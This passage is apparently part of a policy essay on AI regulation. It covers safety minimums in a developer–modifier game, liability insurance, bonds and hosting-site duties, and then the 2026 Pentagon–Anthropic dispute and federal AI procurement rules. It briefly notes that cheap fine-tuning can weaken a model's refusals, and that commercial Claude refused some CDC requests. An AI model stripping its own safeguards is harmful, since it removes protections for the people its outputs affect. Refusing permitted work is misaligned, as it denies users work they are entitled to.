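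A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but other rules can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the paper's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a badly chosen rule could reduce safety by almost a quarter. Lower minimums have no effect. A minimum above 0.5 can't backfire, by definition, as long as both firms stay in the market. But a minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would leave it with no profit at an equal split, and any extra cost would then drive it out of the market.

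Rules for both parties avoid the problem because the developer can no longer pass its work on. Even a minimum of 0.25 for the developer, which it was already meeting, would keep the product's safety at 0.50 if the split stayed equal. The stricter pair of rules in the last row doubles safety and raises both parties' profits.

The two firms couldn't reach that result through a promise alone. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its word, but could earn 0.31 by adding only 0.25 of safety. That would leave the developer with 0.125, so it wouldn't invest 0.50. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest this may be why some companies call for it.

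The effect also appears when the firms invest in both performance and safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of that game and found that the minimum backfired when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

### How much depends on the bargain

People who modify open-weight models mostly don't bargain with the developer, which may never hear of them. The backfiring result holds without bargaining, for any fixed split that gives both sides something, but it requires the developer to have a stake in the finished product. When the developer's share is 20 percent, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If its share is zero, the developer in the game invests nothing in safety even without a rule, so a rule can't make it cut back.

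Developers do train safeguards into models they give away, for reasons the game leaves out. If they do this partly because they fear being blamed for what modifiers do, a weak rule for modifiers could still backfire, because developers might expect modifiers to fix whatever they neglected. If developers make their models safe mainly for their own products, a rule for modifiers should make little difference.

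A bigger obstacle to applying the result is that the specialist in the game can only make a model safer. Makers of permissive models reduce safety, and many would ignore a safety minimum. The result is therefore most relevant to firms that pay for a closed model and adapt it for their own customers.

Even there, the result depends on how economists model the market. Tsoy, who includes competition between the firms that buy access, finds that minimum standards do not backfire. Standards for either the developer or its customers increase spending on safety, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The results are similar in an extension where the developer is liable for accidents, and in one case the developer passes the cost on through its access fees. A developer that gives its model away can't do this because it charges no fee. *Modeling the Economic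 Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) lets the developer choose how open to make its model, but the developer still shares revenue with the other firm under a contract.

Bargaining would also have helped in the example where the harm was 100. A liable modifier with assets of 40 could have paid the developer 35 to prevent the harm, leaving both better off. A rule that makes modifiers solely responsible may therefore work acceptably where they have contracts with the developer, and badly where they download the model for free.

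### Insurance and bonds

A government could require modifiers to carry liability insurance, which few judgment-proof modifiers would buy voluntarily. Someone who owns $30,000 and buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise bear (Shavell 1986).

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows how requiring people to buy liability insurance can reduce risk. Suppose someone who owns $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected loss is $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000, which may deter them from taking the risk. If the insurer can see how careful they are and adjusts the premium, they also have more reason to take care. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premiums, whereas without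 insurance it would save them $100.

Insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions they take. In another of Shavell's examples, someone who owns 50 can spend 2.49 to reduce the chance of a harm of 100 from 15 to 10 percent. This reduces their expected loss by 2.50 (5 percent of the 50 they could lose), so it is just worthwhile. Once they have paid an insurance premium, they have less than 50 left to lose, so the precaution is no longer worth its cost.

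An insurer could partly check a modifier's work by running standard tests on the model before quoting a price. The tests would catch a model that readily recommends dangerous doses, but probably not one that does so only in rare circumstances. Insurance is therefore likely to make modifiers more careful about common failures, but could make them less careful about hidden ones.

The alternative is a bond, a deposit that the modifier loses if its model does harm. In the example where the harm is 100, any bond above 60 would lead the modifier to take care, because it would stand to lose more than it would spend on prevention. A bond doesn't weaken the incentive to be careful as insurance can, but a modifier that owns only 40 can't post one that large.

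Either requirement would exclude some people whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell notes that a company can often borrow against its future earnings to pay a premium, but someone whose reward isn't money can't. Many hobbyists who publish models for free are in that position. A researcher who retrains a model for a minority language might have to stop, while a well-funded company selling a permissive model could easily pay.

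Shavell also thinks insurance or bond requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm can hurt only its own customers, because they can consider the risk before buying. The argument for these requirements is therefore stronger when a model can hurt other people, such as tenants who receive letters their landlord wrote with it, or when customers can't judge the risk, as with many chatbots.

### Duties for hosting sites

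Insurance and bonds work only if someone can stop an uninsured modifier from publishing. The sites that host models are in the best position to do this. Shavell's analysis supports making a third party liable for someone else's harm if it has assets to lose and some control over that person's behaviour. A large hosting site has assets to lose, and it can refuse an upload or remove a model. The benefit of making it liable depends on whether it can tell a careful modifier from a careless one.

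Suppose a site hosts 1,000 modified models, ten of which would each cause 100 in harm. Screening costs 0.5 per model and catches eight of the ten, so the site would spend 500 to prevent 800 in harm, which is worthwhile. If only two models were harmful, it would spend the same 500 to prevent at most 200. A site could reduce the cost by screening only the popular models, since a small share of models gets most of the downloads.

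Full liability would probably make sites too cautious. Suppose a permissive model for fiction writers earns the site 1, is worth 20 to its users, and has a 2 percent chance of causing harm of 100. The site would earn 1 and expect to pay 2, so it would remove the model.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require a site to identify uploaders, run a standard test and act on complaints, and protect it from liability if it did. As with the negligence rule, the site would have a clear reason to comply, and it could keep the fiction model. The regulator would have to choose a good test and keep it up to date, because a site would have little reason to do more than the law required.

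Modifiers could also share files directly or move to another site, as has already happened with many permissive models. A duty that applied only to the largest site would inconvenience people who want an easy-to-install model, but it wouldn't stop a determined user.

Identifying uploaders would solve only the problem of defendants who can't be found. A modifier with a verified name and 40 units of assets still has no reason to spend 60 on safety. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who wouldn't be deterred by losing their assets. These might suit modifiers who knowingly publish a dangerous model, but would be harsh for a hobbyist whose creative-writing model turned out to refuse too little.

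Some victims would still find nobody who could pay them. Shavell's 1986 paper mentions public compensation funds, such as those for people injured by uninsured drivers. A fund might also deliver money more cheaply than lawsuits do. Shavell cites a survey in which American victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid. But if developers and hosting sites financed the fund through a flat levy, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one.

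## What happens when a government buyer sets the terms

Courts influence a vendor's settings by making some of them expensive. A government can also influence them as a customer, by refusing to buy a model whose limits it dislikes. In 2026 the Pentagon did this to Anthropic and then went much further. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether one vendor can keep a limit when a very large customer wants it removed.

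US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. A few months later the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions.

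| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every Pentagon AI contract must permit "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI announces a Pentagon deal within hours |
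| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" under two different laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in California, suspends the orders and one of the designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in force while it considers the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures before her were unlawful |
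| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

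### Who decides about lawful uses

The Pentagon holds that the law limits what the military may do, and that a supplier has no business adding limits of its own. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on, commanders can't be sure what the system will do.

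Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave two examples. He said that in December 2025 the company proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time whenever it needed an exception to a limit. An officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a supplier to answer. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

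Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and defended the last two on different grounds. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, its argument was partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and partly about rights. Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency that may lawfully read one person's public posts could use a model to read and cross-reference everybody's.

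A supplier is well placed to make the argument about reliability because it has tested the product, just as a crane maker is well placed to state a maximum load. The argument about rights is harder for a company to win. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress is supposed to fix it, and voters never chose Amodei to do so. But a company doesn't need democratic authority to decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

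### Why two courts disagreed

Neither court said the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. They disagreed over whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk, and the two laws at issue are worded differently.

The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't meet this definition and that the government had punished it for criticizing official policy. Officials also kept seeking access to Anthropic's models, which isn't how they usually treat a suspected saboteur. Lin pointed out that on 24 February Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative to designating Anthropic a risk, to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the government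 was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The 2018 law in the Washington case is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage stating that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

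The order of events gives each side some support. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which fits the majority's account. But the quarrel was already in the newspapers by then. A disagreement over two clauses also doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Lin found that he had no authority to do that.

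The judges also drew different conclusions from the same technical facts. Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government eventually stopped relying on the risk of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic could hide something in an update. At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black box.

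The worry about updates is reasonable, because testers who can only question a model may miss behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. But it applies to every vendor, and the Pentagon has already taken one sensible precaution by using several models.

The majority's reading could affect much more than this dispute, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some lawful requests. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it to deny its function, and motive doesn't matter, almost any strict value setting in a Pentagon system could justify a designation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials from both parties told the court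 the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

### The rivals that took the work

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to them by September. Maven, a system the military uses in operations, had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, but the work evidently continued after the move.

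OpenAI's agreement reportedly included its own safeguard, a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later published and Lin's order quotes. He wrote the memo the day his company lost the customer to a rival, so it isn't a neutral assessment. The order doesn't explain how the layer works.

If the layer is a filter that can block a request, it could be stronger than Anthropic's restrictions, which Lin calls "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A breach would have come to light only through a leak, an audit or an admission.

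A filter's strength would also make it more vulnerable under the Washington ruling, because blocking a lawful request denies a function far more directly than a contract clause does. OpenAI would have trouble tightening such a filter later. In June a presidential memo required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Any customer might like a guarantee that its vendor won't quietly change the settings after the sale, but a hospital, for example, would have to bargain for it.

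### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. It also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses high because it was suing over them, but most of the threatened cost clearly came from the punishment rather than the lost contract.

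Lin's injunction prevented much of this. In the month before it took effect, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Washington designation kept Anthropic out of defence contracts, but the company could still work with other agencies, as MeriTalk reported in April.

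Over the same months, Anthropic kept gaining consumers and business customers. The government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that it had suffered no lasting harm. Lin replied that this reflected her injunction. Neither the growth nor the valuation shows that customers were rewarding the refusal, because businesses were buying Claude largely for its coding tools.

Anthropic never agreed to remove the two prohibitions, but they no longer restrict the Pentagon, which now does the work with other companies' models. As in the two-vendor game, the strict vendor lost the customer to its rivals. Here, the Pentagon also tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. A vendor with less revenue elsewhere might have had to give in by 27 February.

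### Rules for civilian agencies

The White House budget office has written different rules for the rest of the federal government. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo known as M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply an executive order of July 2025 titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Every new contract for a language model must include terms on two principles:

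- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

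Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents. They must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, summaries of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If an agency wants more, it can ask about the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, what kinds of output its filters restrict, its tests for political bias, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. It can also ask a reseller to reveal any filters, instructions or further training the reseller added. Where possible, agencies should avoid demanding the model's parameters.

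A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. But the memo sets no pass mark and doesn't define "partisan" or "ideological", so two agencies could read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions.

The rules don't cover national security systems, although the memo encourages agencies to apply them to those systems where practicable. They don't bind agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence, though those agencies should still check it against the principles. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own paperwork is exempt too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

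The exception for judgments that are prompted or readily accessible matters most for value customization. If an analyst asks for the strongest conservative case against a regulation, the model can write it, because the user prompted the judgment. A tutoring tool with a setting labelled "progressive" may also be acceptable, since the user can see the label. A vendor that secretly instructed its model to favour one party would break the rule, and so might one that guessed each user's politics and adjusted the answers without telling anyone. It is less clear whether a vendor could satisfy the rule by publishing a long system prompt that few users would read.

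M-26-04, the civilian memo, and Hegseth's January order treat a vendor's limits on use very differently. The memo calls for the vendor's acceptable use policy, on the assumption that one exists, but doesn't specify which requests a model must accept. A vendor could comply with it and still refuse to let an agency use its model for surveillance. Hegseth's order rules out any use restriction that goes beyond the law.

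### A government setting or a new default

Federal purchasing rules could change AI models for everyone if vendors found it easier to sell a single version. Cheap customization makes that less likely. Suppose a separate government setting costs $200,000 to test and review, as in the earlier example. That is 0.1% of a $200 million agreement, so the vendor can meet the government's terms without changing the public default. A small vendor with a $300,000 contract can't afford this as easily. It would either adjust its only model or stay out of the federal market.

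Vendors have been building government versions of their models, including Claude Gov and the government-tuned commercial models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic and its partners then arranged for a model that suited the agency's work. M-26-04 expires in 2028, which also favours a separate setting, because a vendor can drop one much more easily than it can undo changes to a base model.

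Still, the neutrality principle covers what developers build in during training, and a base model's training affects every product made from it. A developer worried about a later dispute might train its next model more cautiously on political subjects instead of relying on an instruction added for federal customers. There is little evidence so far on whether developers do this.

Penalties that extend beyond the contract put stronger pressure on the default. If Hegseth's ban on contractors had survived, an accounting firm with one military client would have had to give up Claude for all its work. Anthropic couldn't have avoided this by offering the Pentagon a separate setting, because the penalty applied to the company and not to a version of its product. If the full Washington court upholds the designation, other vendors may settle disputes about military use early to protect the rest of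 their business.

### When the vendor could easily build it

A vendor could once turn down an awkward request by saying that its model wouldn't do the job and that changing it would take months. That excuse is less convincing now that a training run costing less than $100 can weaken a model's refusals. A customer as large as the Pentagon could even train an open-weight model itself, if it were willing to give up the best closed models.

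Anthropic said that Claude would do one job badly and that it didn't want Claude to do the other. It never claimed that it couldn't build a version without refusals. Cheap customization doesn't weaken the first reason, because removing refusals doesn't make a model better at telling soldiers from civilians. Better models will weaken it, and Amodei allowed for this when he said that some uses were outside what "today's technology" could do safely. The second reason doesn't depend on technology, and it lasts as long as the company's owners and staff hold to it and the law lets them.

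The law only partly protects vendors that refuse a government's terms. In the United States, a vendor's right to refuse without further punishment now depends on which statute the government uses. In Europe, as Constantin points out, the AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a company that refused a defence ministry would have only its contract to rely on.

Consumer markets differ from this case in ways that mostly favour the vendor. No single subscriber can threaten a chatbot company with billions in losses, forbid others to deal with it or force it to provide its service. A vendor can also monitor how subscribers use a model and close their accounts. Selling looser settings to vetted customers depends on this monitoring, which is impossible when the model runs on classified systems the vendor can't see.

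The Pentagon also has a better claim than a private customer to choose its own settings, because it answers to Congress, the courts and the voters, whereas nobody reviews a landlord's letters to his tenants before he sends them. That check is weaker for secret programmes, since the people under surveillance may never learn of it and so can't object.
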